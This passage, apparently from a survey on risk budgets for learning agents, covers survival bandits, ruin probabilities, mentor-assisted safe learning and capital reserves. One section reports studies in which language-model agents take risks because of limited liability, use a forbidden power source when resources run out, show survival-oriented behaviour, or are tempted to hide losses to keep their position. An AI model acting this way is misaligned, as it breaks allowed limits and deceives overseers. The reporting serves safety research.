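| Take the pavement | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With two failures left, the robot may take either route. With one left, it must take the pavement, and with none left, it must stay at the depot.

The calculation depends only on which events are possible, not how likely they are. A one-in-a-billion collision therefore uses as much of the minimal budget as a likely one. If a failure is possible on every metre of a busy street, and there is no limit on how far the robot may have to travel, no finite budget is enough. The method suits places where some actions cannot fail, such as stopping inside a fenced yard.

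It also needs a map of the possible events. Castellano and colleagues show that the learner can build one by sampling each action in each state often enough to see every possible outcome, which is much easier than estimating the probabilities accurately. But with 100 states, four actions and outcomes as rare as 1%, their formula requires about 1,820 samples of each action in each state, or 728,000 in total, to be 99.9% sure the map is complete. An action that fails 1% of the time would fail about 18 times in those 1,820 samples. The company would have to do the sampling in a simulator, because testing even one such action on the street would use up the budget it is planning.

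If no simulator is good enough, the company can at least begin cautiously. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) also include the remaining budget in the state, but they start training with a smaller budget than the real one. They raise this starting budget while measured costs stay within it and lower it when costs far exceed it. In their experiments, smaller budgets usually led to smaller bursts of cost during training. The schedule is a heuristic with no proven limit on the number of failures, and Sootla and colleagues consider it nearly impossible for a learner without a model of its environment to avoid violations completely.

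## Learning with a budget that can run out

The damage budgets of Castellano and colleagues can only shrink, but the delivery company's repair fund also receives income, which depends partly on the robot's choices. The survival bandit models this situation. A learner chooses repeatedly among options of unknown quality, each gain or loss changes its budget, and play ends when the budget reaches zero. The model is a surplus process in which the learner's choices determine the gains and losses.

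Perotto, Bourgais and colleagues (2019), in *Open Problem*, defined the survival bandit and asked how to measure regret when a learner must earn rewards without running out of budget. They also asked what the best strategy is, and whether guarantees for budgeted and risk-averse bandits carry over. In budgeted bandits, every choice uses up some of the budget, so it eventually runs out whatever the learner does. Risk-averse bandits penalise variable rewards but have no budget to run out. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, gave the first theoretical answers.

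### No learner can match every rival

Suppose the robot can reach its customers by two routes, and each trip either adds one unit to the repair fund or takes one out. One route adds a unit on 60% of trips and the other on 40%. The fund starts with 10 units.

Perotto, Vakili and colleagues (2021), in *Gambler Bandits and the Regret of Being Ruined*, apply a formula from the classic gambler's ruin problem. If an option wins with probability p above one half, the chance that a budget of b units ever runs out is

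ψ(b) = ((1 − p)/p)^b

If p is one half or less, ruin is certain. Lundberg's inequality holds with equality here, because a loss of one unit cannot take the fund below zero. A robot that knows the better route always takes it, so its chance of ruin is (2/3)^10, about 1.7%.

Suppose a robot doesn't know which route is better, so it tosses a coin to choose its first trip, and someone then tells it the answer. Its chance of ruin is 2.02% if it started with the worse route and 1.73% if it started with the better one, so the coin toss adds 0.14 percentage points on average. The better route earns 0.2 units per trip, or 200,000 over a million trips, so the toss reduces the robot's earnings by an average of about 290 units over a million trips and 29,000 over 100 million.

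In an ordinary bandit, the same mistake would lose the robot 0.4 units once. Here the loss grows in proportion to the horizon, because a ruined robot forfeits everything it would have earned later. No rule for choosing the first route can avoid this, because every rule picks the worse route at least half the time in one of the two possible cases. Riou and colleagues prove more generally that, for every policy, there is some set of options on which its regret against some rival policy grows linearly with the horizon.

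They therefore look for a policy that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no rival does at least as well for every set of options and better for some. To find one, they split the learner's expected reward into two factors:

Expected reward ≈ chance of survival × expected reward if the learner could not go broke

The approximation works for long runs because a sensible learner that survives the early rounds has usually built up a budget large enough to make later ruin unlikely. Its survival therefore depends mostly on its early choices, and after that its choices mostly affect how much it earns.

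The best option for survival may not be the best for earning. In one of Riou and colleagues' simulations, one option gains a unit 50% of the time and loses one 40% of the time. The other gains a unit 10% of the time and loses one 5% of the time. The first earns twice as much on average, but with a budget of 9 it has a 13% chance of ruin, compared with 0.2% for the second. A learner that knew these probabilities would build up its budget with the second option and then switch to the first.

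### Dividing the budget among the options

Riou and colleagues also limit how far a learner can reduce its chance of ruin without knowing the options. Divide the budget B among K options in any proportions, so that option k gets a share B_k. The benchmark is

ψ₁(B₁) × ψ₂(B₂) × … × ψ_K(B_K)

where ψ_k(B_k) is the chance that option k would use up its share if the learner chose nothing else. For gains and losses of one unit, any policy that beats this benchmark for one set of options does worse than it for another. With 10 units and two routes, A and B, the possibilities include:

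| Share for A | Share for B | Chance of ruin if A is better | Chance of ruin if B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 2.6% | 67% |
| 8 | 2 | 3.9% | 44% |
| 5 | 5 | 13% | 13% |

The proof compares the real options with an imagined world in which every option loses on average. For the two routes, the argument is short:

1. Imagine that both routes win only 40% of the time. Every robot eventually goes broke in this world, after a net loss of x units on route A and 10 − x on route B.
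2. Now let A win 60% of the time. Each win on A is 1.5 times as likely as before, and each loss is two thirds as likely. The factors for a win and a loss cancel, so a run with a net loss of x units on A is (2/3)^x times as likely as in the imagined world.
3. If B is the better route instead, the same run is (2/3)^(10−x) times as likely.
4. The robot makes the same choices whenever it sees the same results. The average of the two factors is at least (2/3)^5 for every x, so the average of the two chances of ruin is at least 13%.

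Faster learning cannot overcome this limit, because in the runs that end in ruin, the good route looks just as bad as the other one.

A family of policies called EXPLOIT reaches the benchmark. The learner gives each option a share of the budget and uses an option only while its share lasts. It runs out of budget only if every share runs out, so the order in which it tries the options does not affect the chance of ruin. With five units for each route, the 40% route's share runs out after 25 trips on average if the robot keeps taking it. The 60% route's share has a (2/3)^5 chance, about 13%, of ever running out. One of the simplest EXPLOIT policies always chooses the option with the highest total winnings so far.

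For a tolerance of 0.5%, a robot that knows the better route needs a budget of 14 units, since (2/3)^14 is about 0.34%. A robot that doesn't know which route is better and splits its budget equally needs 28 units.

The budget needed depends on how many of the options are bad. If one of ten routes wins 60% of the time and the other nine win 40%, splitting the budget equally among them requires 140 units in total. If five of the ten win 60% of the time, 30 units are enough, because the search fails only if bad luck uses up the shares of all five good routes. Each bad route that the company can rule out in a simulator saves that route's share of the budget.

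Partial knowledge reduces the budget needed by less than one might expect. If the company is 90% sure that route A is better, it can keep the average chance of ruin just below 0.5% by giving 15 units to A and 9 to B, a total only four units lower than the equal split. Even a company that is 99% sure needs 19 units. B's share protects the company if it is wrong about A, so the company can do without most of that share only if a mistake is very unlikely.

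### Exploring more as the budget grows

EXPLOIT policies can abandon a good option forever. Suppose the second route wins 55% of the time instead of 40%, so a robot can survive on either route. If each route is given five units, the better route still has a 13% chance of using up its share. Even under the best EXPLOIT policy, about 9% of the surviving robots end up permanently on the worse route. Survivors therefore earn about 4% less than they could have, however long they run.

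Riou and colleagues' main algorithm, EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, corrects this by using gains to pay for more exploration. It works as follows:

1. Divide the initial budget B equally among the options.
2. Among the options whose shares have not run out, choose by average reward plus a bonus for having little data.
3. When the budget exceeds n × B², where n is a number fixed in advance, divide the larger budget afresh and give every option another chance, including the abandoned ones.
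4. Do the same at 2n × B², 3n × B² and so on.

With n = 1 and B = 10, the robot reopens both routes when its fund passes 100, with about 50 units for each. Riou and colleagues' bound limits the added risk from all this later exploration to less than two in a billion for either pair of routes. The policy is Pareto-optimal if n grows slowly with the horizon T, for example as log T. Setting n this way requires knowing the horizon in advance, and Riou and colleagues conjecture that no policy can be Pareto-optimal without this knowledge.

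They tested EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE over 20,000 rounds with a budget of 9, on the two options from their earlier example and a third that loses on average. Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that chooses each option with the probability that it is the best, ran out of budget in 30% of 200 runs. UCB, also standard, uses the same kind of bonus as step 2 but doesn't split the budget into shares, and it ran out in 10%. Three versions of EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE ran out in 4.5% to 8%. The formula for equal shares predicts 6.4%. 200 runs are too few to show which version is best.

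The earlier experiment by Perotto, Vakili and colleagues ranked the standard algorithms the other way round. It used ten options that won between 45% and 55% of the time, a budget of 10 and 5,000 rounds:

| Method | Runs survived |
|---|---|
| Always choose the best option | 86% |
| Choose at random on 10% of rounds, otherwise the best average so far | 37% |
| Thompson sampling | 36% |
| UCB1 (a common version of UCB) | 25% |
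| Always choose at random | 12% |

An operator therefore cannot assume that one standard algorithm is generally safer than another. Learning theorists value UCB1 for its low regret, but it had the lowest survival rate of the learning algorithms in this test. It explores heavily at the start, when the budget is smallest.

Later researchers have estimated the chance of ruin by bootstrapping, which means simulating futures by resampling the rewards a learner has already seen. This method can adapt to many patterns of gains and losses. But if an option has won its first three rounds, the simulations show no losses from it, so the estimate is least reliable at the start, when the learner needs it most.

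A learner can explore more at the start if running out of budget does not end the whole process. Nouli, Sentenac and Schiffer (2026), in *SHPRR*, consider a company that tests possible replacements for a system already in use. The learner has a fixed budget for its total shortfall against the current system, and refills it by getting better results than that system. At the end, the learner recommends one candidate.

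Their algorithm drops the weaker half of the candidates after each phase. Early tests use the most budget on average because most of the poor candidates are still present, so the algorithm can reserve more of the budget for them. With eight candidates and three phases, the strongest setting gives the first phase 57% of the budget instead of a third. The algorithm suits a robot that can return to a known safe route when the testing budget runs out. If running out would mean closing the whole service, EXPLOIT's more cautious approach makes more sense.

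### What the model leaves out

In the survival bandit, gains offset losses, an assumption that is reasonable for money but often wrong for harm. Riou and colleagues' main example is a medical trial in which a cure counts as a gain and a harmful side effect as a loss. An ethics committee sets the budget in advance, and the trial stops when the budget runs out.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the trial has cured 1,000 more patients than it has harmed. The next 1,000 patients could then all be harmed without triggering the rule. EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE would also test the inferior treatment more because of the earlier cures. Since curing some patients does not offset harm to others, a trial could use cures to compare the treatments but count harms in a separate budget that never refills.

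The model also has no step that ends learning while the learner still has money. The company can use the model's methods to help size the repair fund, but it still needs its separate limit of five failures.

One result does apply to that limit. A learner can avoid ruin entirely by always choosing the option with the best average so far, if at least one option never causes a loss and the budget is larger than the number of other options. If the budget counts only failures, this works like Castellano and colleagues' rule of discarding an action after its first failure. A budget of five is then enough to search five routes, as long as one never fails.

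The model also caps each loss at one unit. Even below this cap, uneven losses complicate the theory because an option can overshoot its share of the budget. Riou and colleagues deal with this by retiring options slightly early, which uses at most K + 1 units of budget, or three units when there are two routes. They have not proved that their algorithm remains Pareto-optimal in this case. The model does not cover heavy-tailed losses, so a company that faces them has to limit the damage from each trip before it can use these methods.

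### How a shrinking budget changes an agent's choices

An AI agent that plans its own actions may recognise that its work ends when the budget runs out, and choose differently as a result. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) call this effect survival pressure in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*. They study an agent that knows the odds of each action's outcomes and acts for a principal, the person or company that gave it the task.

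Survival pressure works in two opposite directions. The agent wants to stay active because it can earn more later, which encourages caution. But it also has limited liability. If it has 10 units left and causes a loss of 100, its own total falls by only 10, and the other 90 fall on someone else. This encourages risk. The balance depends on how much budget and time remain:

| | Little time left | Much time left |
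|---|---|---|
| Small budget | Takes risks | Plays safe |
| Large budget | Maximises average reward | Maximises average reward |

A coin game shows how the agent's interests can differ from the principal's. The agent starts with $1 and has three rounds. In each round it can flip a silver coin, which always pays $1, or a gold coin, which wins or loses $10 with equal probability. Play stops if the money runs out.

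The agent's best plan starts with the gold coin and gives an expected final balance of $6.88, compared with $6.50 if it starts with silver. These figures count any debt as zero. If the principal has to pay the debt, the same plan leaves an average of $1.25, compared with $4 for flipping the silver coin three times. With ten rounds, the agent should start with silver, because if it went broke immediately, it would miss too many later rounds.

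Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave this game to five language models from 2024 and 2025. Three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold in the three-round game and silver in the ten-round game. When told to answer the short game quickly, they chose silver. The other two models, which lacked extended reasoning, chose silver in both games. The test was very small, and the prompt told the models to maximise expected returns. The test therefore shows that these models could work out the advantage of limited liability, but gives little evidence about what they would do without that instruction.

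Harsher penalties do not solve the problem. In another example, an assistant has one answer left to give, and the user will leave if their satisfaction, now at 10 points, runs out. The assistant can choose among three answers:

| Answer | Possible results | True average | Average as the assistant counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | Always gains 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 90% gains 10, 10% loses 20 | 7 | 8 |
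| Very detailed | 95% gains 10, 5% loses 100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user, but the assistant chooses the very detailed one because neither loss can take away more than 10 points. Raising the penalty from 100 points to a million would not change its choice.

The designer can instead reward an alternative that cannot lead to the bad result. Here the vague answer would have to be worth more than 9 points. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that this method works if the safe and risky actions have no possible results in common, but that condition will often not hold. A longer planning horizon can also help, but it may have to be very long. In the assistant example, the agent stops choosing the risky answer at low budgets only once the horizon reaches a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

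This is a problem for budgets with an end date. If the delivery company resets the robot's budget every month, a robot with one unit left on the last day has almost nothing to lose. The company could forbid any action whose largest possible loss exceeds the remaining budget. The budget would then cover every permitted loss in full, so the robot would no longer have limited liability. The rule would prohibit the gold coin at $1 and leave the assistant with only the vague answer. The rule also requires a reliable upper limit on each loss, so it cannot replace the separate limit on terminal harm.

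The theory assumes perfect planning and known odds, but language models also respond to scarcity in simulations that don't meet those assumptions. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), agents based on the model Qwen 2.5 72B shared a battery cooperatively until it ran out, then all switched to a forbidden power source. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports survival-oriented behaviour in a simulated world where agents could gather energy, share it or attack each other, although nobody had told them to survive.

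A case in *Survive at All Costs* (2026) is closer to a failure budget. An agent manages a company's financial files and reports, and will lose its position if the company makes repeated losses. The paper introduces a benchmark of 1,000 scenarios and finds that leading models may act riskily under such pressure. Simulated threats are weak evidence of how often this would happen in real use, but an agent in this position has a reason to hide losses and the means to do it. An operator who lets an agent see its remaining budget should therefore not let it edit the record of its failures.

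## Asking for help instead of spending failures

A survival bandit learns that a route is bad by losing money on it. When terminal harm is at stake, the delivery company can tolerate only five such losses. If the robot can ask a mentor what to do, it can learn that an action is dangerous without trying it, and asking does not use up the failure budget. But questions take the mentor's time, so the robot should ask less and less often while staying almost as safe as the mentor.

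### Multiplying the chances of survival

In the 2024 model of Plaut and colleagues, the learner sees a situation at each step and either acts or asks. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do, and the learner does that. The payoffs are again the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, 1 − h_t, and regret is the mentor's expected product of payoffs minus the learner's, with both judged on the same sequence of situations. It follows that

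Learner's chance of catastrophe = mentor's chance of catastrophe + regret

If the mentor has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe over the run, the company can allow a regret of 0.3%. It doesn't need to multiply by the terminal share q, because the payoffs already measure terminal harm.

The learner never sees these payoffs. People can observe whether a catastrophe happened, but not how likely it was, so the learner can learn only from the mentor's answers.

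Total regret can go to zero as the horizon T grows, even though risk only accumulates during a run. This is possible because the learner knows T in advance, and it follows stricter rules and asks more questions in total when the run is longer.

### Why occasional questions are not enough

Without further assumptions, any learner that asks for help on a vanishing share of its steps can face near-certain catastrophe, even if its mentor is perfectly safe. Plaut and colleagues prove this with a simple environment. Each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and the learner has two actions. The range is divided into equal sections, and a coin toss has decided which action is right in each section. The right action is always safe, while the wrong one is harmless at the edges of the section and most dangerous in the middle, where it causes catastrophe with probability L/2 divided by the number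 of sections. The constant L limits how quickly danger can change between neighbouring situations.

Suppose L = 1, there are 2,000 sections, and the robot asks 1,000 questions in a million steps:

1. An answer in one section reveals nothing about the others, so at least 1,000 sections remain unknown. The robot has to guess on about half of its steps.
2. Half of the guesses are wrong, which makes about 250,000 wrong actions.
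3. A wrong action causes catastrophe with an average probability of only 1 in 8,000. But 250,000/8,000 is about 31, so the chance of surviving them all is about e^(−31).

For the general proof, the number of sections has to grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than T. If there were as many sections as steps, the wrong actions would be so mild that the learner would survive with probability at least about e^(−L/2). Knowing the whole sequence of situations in advance would not help the learner, because it still wouldn't know the right actions.

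### When a mentor's advice is enough

Two assumptions rule out the coin-toss environment. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which policies in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. If the VC dimension is finite, the theorem also requires that the situations are not too concentrated in a small region. A stricter measure is the Littlestone dimension, the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best learner. If the Littlestone dimension is finite, the theorem holds even when an opponent chooses the situations. The coin-toss environment breaks the first assumption because its policies become more complex as the number of sections grows.

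The second assumption, local generalisation, is that advice for one situation is almost as good in a similar one. If the mentor would take action a here and action b in another situation, then

|payoff of a here − payoff of b here| ≤ L × distance between the two situations

Without this assumption, any mistake could be fatal, and Plaut and colleagues prove that a learner with few questions cannot avoid mistakes altogether.

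The algorithm combines a test of familiarity with Hedge, a standard method that keeps a weight for each candidate policy. Let n be the number of dimensions that describe a situation, and r the distance within which the learner trusts earlier advice. For two possible actions, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Make a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class, and give each the same weight.
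2. On a random share of steps, equal to 1/√(T·rⁿ), ask the mentor. Lower the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. On the other steps, draw a policy at random in proportion to the weights and see which action it proposes.
4. Among the stored situations in which the mentor took that same action, find the nearest. If it is more than r away, ask the mentor and store the answer.
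5. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

A mistake here means an action that differs from the mentor's, whether or not it breaks a safety limit. Hedge limits the number of mistakes to about T·rⁿ. The familiarity test limits the loss from each mistake to at most L·r, because the mentor took the same action in a situation no more than r away. Two products of probabilities never differ by more than the sum of the differences between their factors, so regret is at most about L·T·r^(n+1).

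A smaller r reduces regret but requires more questions. Plaut and colleagues set r to T^(−2/(2n+1)), which makes both regret and the share of steps with a question go to zero. For a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives:

| Dimensions | Mistakes | Cost of each mistake | Regret | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 250,000 |
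| 5 | 3.5 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 530,000 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

In one dimension, the robot asks on a tenth of its steps and adds one percentage point to the mentor's risk. In ten dimensions, it asks on nearly three quarters of its steps and could still add up to 52 points under the bound. The number of answers needed to cover an n-dimensional space to within a distance r grows as 1/rⁿ, so a robot that can't ask constantly has to rely on advice given in situations not very similar to its own.

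The company can lower r to meet its tolerance of 0.5%. In one dimension, this takes about 119,000 questions instead of 100,000. In ten dimensions, the formula requires more than a million questions, so the mentor has to choose every action.

The missing factors could easily change these conclusions. One factor of ln T, which is about 14 here, would raise 0.01 to 0.14. Regret also grows in proportion to L. The algorithm doesn't need L as an input, but the company needs a value for L to judge the guarantee. Estimating it requires knowing how fast the probability of catastrophe changes from one situation to the next, which may be as hard as estimating q.

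### A guarantee with explicit constants

For one dimension, Plaut and colleagues also give a simpler algorithm whose bound has no hidden constants. It divides the line into buckets of width 1/g and asks once in each bucket that the learner enters. After T/g steps in the same bucket, it splits the bucket in half, so that places the learner visits often get more questions. If the mentor's rule divides the line into at most K intervals, then

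Regret ≤ 2LKT/g²

and the learner asks at most (D + 4)g questions, where D is the distance between the most extreme situations it meets.

Suppose the robot only has to decide whether to stop, and the mentor stops whenever a person is closer than some fixed distance. Then K = 2. With L = 1 and D = 1, a regret of 0.5% over a million steps requires g to be about 28,000, and the robot asks at most 141,000 questions. At one step per second, the robot could ask a question about every seven seconds for 278 hours, so each robot would need its own mentor.

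A fleet does better if every robot can use every answer immediately. For 1,000 robots and a billion steps in total, the same 0.5% takes at most about 4.5 million questions, or one per robot every four minutes. If each answer takes ten seconds, the company needs about 45 mentors on duty at a time.

### Irreversible dynamics and reward

The 2024 model judges the learner and the mentor on the same situations, so it does not penalise a learner for steering into situations that the mentor would have avoided. It also ignores reward, so a robot that stays in its depot could do very well. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the approach to Markov decision processes with irreversible actions, infinitely many states and no resets. The mentor now follows a separate path. The proof uses three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one:

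1. **Fewer answers.** Take a standard learner that finds out the right action after every step, and let it learn from only k randomly chosen steps. The bound on its mistakes becomes about T/k times as large.
2. **Catastrophe.** Add the familiarity test, so that each mistake costs at most L·r.
3. **Reward.** Keep the algorithm unchanged. It never uses the payoffs, so its guarantee holds for every payoff function with local generalisation, including functions built from the environment's transition probabilities. The learner's path therefore cannot drift far from the mentor's, and its regret in reward is at most T + 1 times its regret in avoiding catastrophe.

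With the paper's settings and a million steps, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret for catastrophe is about 0.03 with 32,000 questions in one dimension, and 0.53 with 534,000 questions in ten. These settings are not the best for every horizon. In one dimension, the same formulas give a regret of 0.005 for about 28,000 questions in total if 14,000 of them are random and r = 1/14,000. In ten dimensions, no choice of settings gives a useful result.

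The regret in reward is only sublinear. In one dimension it can reach about 32,000 out of a possible million, which is what a robot would lose on average from a 3.2% chance of falling into a trap at the first step. A company that must limit terminal harm should therefore ask for the bound on catastrophe rather than the one on reward.

### Delegating whenever an action might be a trap

A learner can also decide when to ask by tracking which hypotheses about the world are still plausible. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the agent a list of N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. The agent deletes a hypothesis once its probability falls below a threshold η. The advisor never enters a trap and takes the best long-term action with at least some small probability s. The agent regularly draws a hypothesis according to its current probability and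 follows the best policy for it, but it takes an action itself only if the advisor might take the same action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise, it lets the advisor choose.

As long as the true hypothesis remains on the list, every action the agent takes alone is one that the real advisor might take, so it cannot lead to a trap. The agent is in danger only if it deletes the truth by mistake, which happens with a probability of at most about ηN. With ten hypotheses and a tolerance of 0.5%, η has to be 1/2,000. Kosoy's bound on the number of delegations is then roughly

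(ln N/η) × (1/s + number of actions)

With s = 0.1 and four actions, this comes to about 64,000, however long the agent runs.

Kosoy's agent also approaches the best possible performance, even if the advisor's choices are usually mediocre. The learner of Plaut and colleagues is only guaranteed to approach the mentor's performance. But Kosoy assumes a finite number of states and a finite list of possible environments that includes the real one. If the real environment is missing, the safety argument fails, and the agent can't tell from the list that anything is missing.

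### Pessimistic agents

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow infinitely many models of the world. At each step, their agent takes the models in order of probability, most likely first, until they cover a fraction β of its belief, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among those models.

Such an agent would explore very little on its own, so it sometimes defers to a mentor. It samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its beliefs, and defers if the mentor's expected reward under those models exceeds its own worst-case expected reward by more than a random margin. It also defers if its worst-case expected reward is zero. In the long run, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers goes to zero.

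The safety theorem concerns any event that has never happened before. The probability that the agent itself ever causes the event for the first time is at most

(1 − β)/(c·w)

where w is the initial probability of the true model. The proof imagines a second model that matches the true one until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. The constant c is this model's initial probability divided by w. While the second model is among those the agent considers, causing the event has a worst case of zero, so the agent either does something else or defers.

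The theorem can cover events that designers have not described or even thought of, which no failure budget can do. But the required pessimism can be extreme. If w = 1/1,000 and c = 1/100, a tolerance of 0.5% requires an agent that is 99.999995% pessimistic. Letting the mentor choose every action for a period can raise w before the agent takes over. The theorem also covers only the first occurrence of an event, so it gives no protection once the mentor has caused the event. Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long the agent takes to match the mentor, and the agent requires far too much computation for any rich set of models.

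*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a newer design that replaces the worst case over many models with a single imagined penalty. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent treats a large negative reward as possible. After long experience of good rewards, it has little to gain from a novel plan and much to lose. It yields to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, and it also lets mentors take over at random times so that it can learn from them.

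This agent never triggers an event before a mentor does if the penalty is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is a constant. Each extra bit doubles the required penalty. Ignoring C, an event that takes 100 bits to describe requires a penalty of about 10^30, and the bound on how often the agent yields for safety grows in proportion. This guarantee holds only for the mathematical agent. *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* points out that cosmic rays could corrupt a real computer's memory in any pattern, so no machine is safe with probability 1.

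The random handovers become rare very slowly. If the agent discounts rewards by 1% per step, Ebtekar and Cohen's schedule still has a mentor in control about 70% of the time around step one million.

Nobody can compute this agent exactly, so a real system must use a learned predictor. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) calculates how much earlier such a system has to defer to be as safe as the ideal agent. Suppose the penalty is 99 and the predicted probabilities of whole sequences of events are off by at most 1%. The system's estimated value can then be too high by as much as 1, so it should defer when its estimate falls to 0 instead of −1. With an error of 2%, it should defer at 1, the highest possible value, so it would always defer. A larger penalty protects against more events but requires a more accurate predictor.

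### Mentors who make mistakes

If the company allocates half of its 0.5% tolerance to regret, the mentor's policy may carry a risk of at most 0.25% over a million steps. With q = 1/1,000, that allows 2.5 expected failures, or about one every 111 hours of continuous driving. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

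Asking a mentor what they would do is safer than asking them to approve the robot's plan, because a mentor who only vetoes bad plans has to recognise every dangerous sequence of actions. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor might fail to recognise such a sequence even if they would never carry it out themselves. But a mentor who takes over halfway has to start from the situation the robot has created, and they may not know how to recover from it, just as a driver who never gets into a skid may not know how to get out of one.

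A comment under *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* describes a weaker form of Kosoy's assumption that the advisor never enters a trap. It allows the advisor a small probability of doing lasting damage. The company would have to subtract that probability from its tolerance.

### Mentors who are slow or absent

In all these models, the environment does not change while the mentor decides. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) shows that if an irreversible event happens in an instant, and its rate depends only on which actions are available to the agent, no amount of monitoring changes its probability. The standard control is a built-in delay before the action.

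Asking before acting provides such a delay if waiting is safe. A bank transfer can usually wait an hour, and a delivery robot can stop on the pavement, but a car on a motorway cannot safely stop in its lane. Even small risks from waiting add up. If the robot asks 100,000 questions and each wait has a one in ten million chance of causing terminal harm, the total risk is 1%, twice the company's tolerance.

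When no mentor is available, the learner may still be able to do nothing. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut consider a learner that either follows an existing policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0, while following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy's reward changes at a limited rate as the input changes, and the policy is known to be good for one completely familiar input.

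Caution is necessary in this model, because a learner that always acts on the first step can have infinite expected regret if extremely unfamiliar inputs are common enough. Caution can still fail if every input is very unfamiliar, because the learner cannot safely find out whether the policy works and learns nothing by abstaining. When inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm achieves sublinear regret by acting only in a trusted region around the familiar input.

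This is useful for recoverable losses, but the learner still needs a mentor where the harm is terminal. The trusted region grows with the horizon, so the learner accepts larger single losses in longer runs. The company could have its robot abstain whenever the mentor is off duty, but it should not let the robot explore during those hours.

### Similarity that misleads

The familiarity test depends on a good measure of distance. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based only on size would still place them close together.

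They reply that the algorithm doesn't need a full description of what makes situations similar, only the distance to the nearest relevant example, using any suitable measure. But their proof assumes that the learner calculates this distance perfectly, which is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, something nobody has built.

One error of this kind can carry more risk than the guarantee allows in total. In the one-dimensional example, the robot makes about 100 mistakes, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. Suppose that in one of them it confuses a crouching child with a parcel, and its action has a 10% chance of causing terminal harm. This single mistake carries ten times the risk that the bound allows for all 100 together.

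The company can partly check the measure using the questions that the robot asks at random. For each question, the company can record what the robot would have done and whether the familiarity test would have allowed it, then count how often the mentor disagrees. A reviewer can judge how dangerous each action would have been. If any would have been seriously dangerous, the robot should ask about all similar cases until someone corrects the measure.

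## Holding capital against a deployed agent's actions

The delivery company accepts a 0.5% chance that its repair fund runs out. Solvency II, the EU's insurance rules, uses the same tolerance, requiring an insurer to hold enough capital to survive a year with 99.5% probability. An operator of AI agents can use the same method for damage that money can repair. But "surviving a year" can be defined in two ways, which require different amounts of capital.

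### Value at risk and non-ruin capital

Value at risk is the loss that has only a stated probability of being exceeded over a fixed period. For capital, this is the smallest starting fund with at most a 0.5% chance of being in deficit at the end of the year. Non-ruin capital is the smallest starting fund with at most a 0.5% chance of being in deficit at any time during the year. Malinovskii (2020), in *Value-at-Risk Substitute for Non-Ruin Capital Is Fallacious and Redundant*, points out that the Solvency II directive refers to both. Its Article 101 requires the value at risk, but its preamble says that ruin should occur in no more than one case in 200.

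Non-ruin capital is always at least as large as capital based on the year-end balance, because a fund that ends the year in deficit was in deficit at some point during the year. A fund that runs out in June can recover by December on paper, but a company that went bankrupt in June would not have collected the income for the rest of the year.

In the running example, a year's losses exceed 27.3 with probability 0.5% and the year's income is 15, so the value at risk is 12.3. A fund of that size has about a 1.1% chance of running out at some point in the year, more than twice the 0.5% tolerance. The non-ruin capital is about 14.2.

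The gap widens over longer periods. Over 25 years the value at risk is zero, because total income will almost certainly exceed total losses by the end. But a company that started with no capital would have an 80% chance of running out of money before then, and the non-ruin capital is about 25.

Malinovskii concludes that value at risk cannot replace non-ruin capital, and attributes its use to its simplicity. Value at risk depends only on the distribution of the year's total losses, and for a large insurer a normal approximation gives a one-line formula. The probability of ruin within a year usually has no simple formula. But Malinovskii argues that good approximations now exist for non-ruin capital too. For example, when income equals average losses, a large insurer's non-ruin capital is roughly the value at risk at half the tolerance. The same approximation works well for the robot, giving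 14.0 instead of 14.2.

An auditor can compare a year-end test with the annual accounts, and the test does little harm if the operator can borrow to cover a temporary deficit. An operator who cannot borrow should use non-ruin capital instead.

Neither measure limits the size of the deficit if the fund fails, which matters most for heavy-tailed losses. Suppose an insurer with n policies holds capital equal to the claim size that, on average, one claim in n exceeds. *Sharp Large Deviation Estimates for Heavy-Tailed Extrema* (Zapata, 2026) shows that the chance of the largest claim exceeding this capital approaches about 63% as n grows.

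### Charging each action to a reserve

An insurer usually sets capital for a whole portfolio. Chen's *Insuring Every Action*, which also supplied the seven classes of agent action, instead sets money aside for each action. The agent only proposes actions. A separate program holds the passwords and processes each proposal in three stages:

1. It quotes a price. The program estimates how much more damage the action could do than the safe default for its class, then adds a margin for error.
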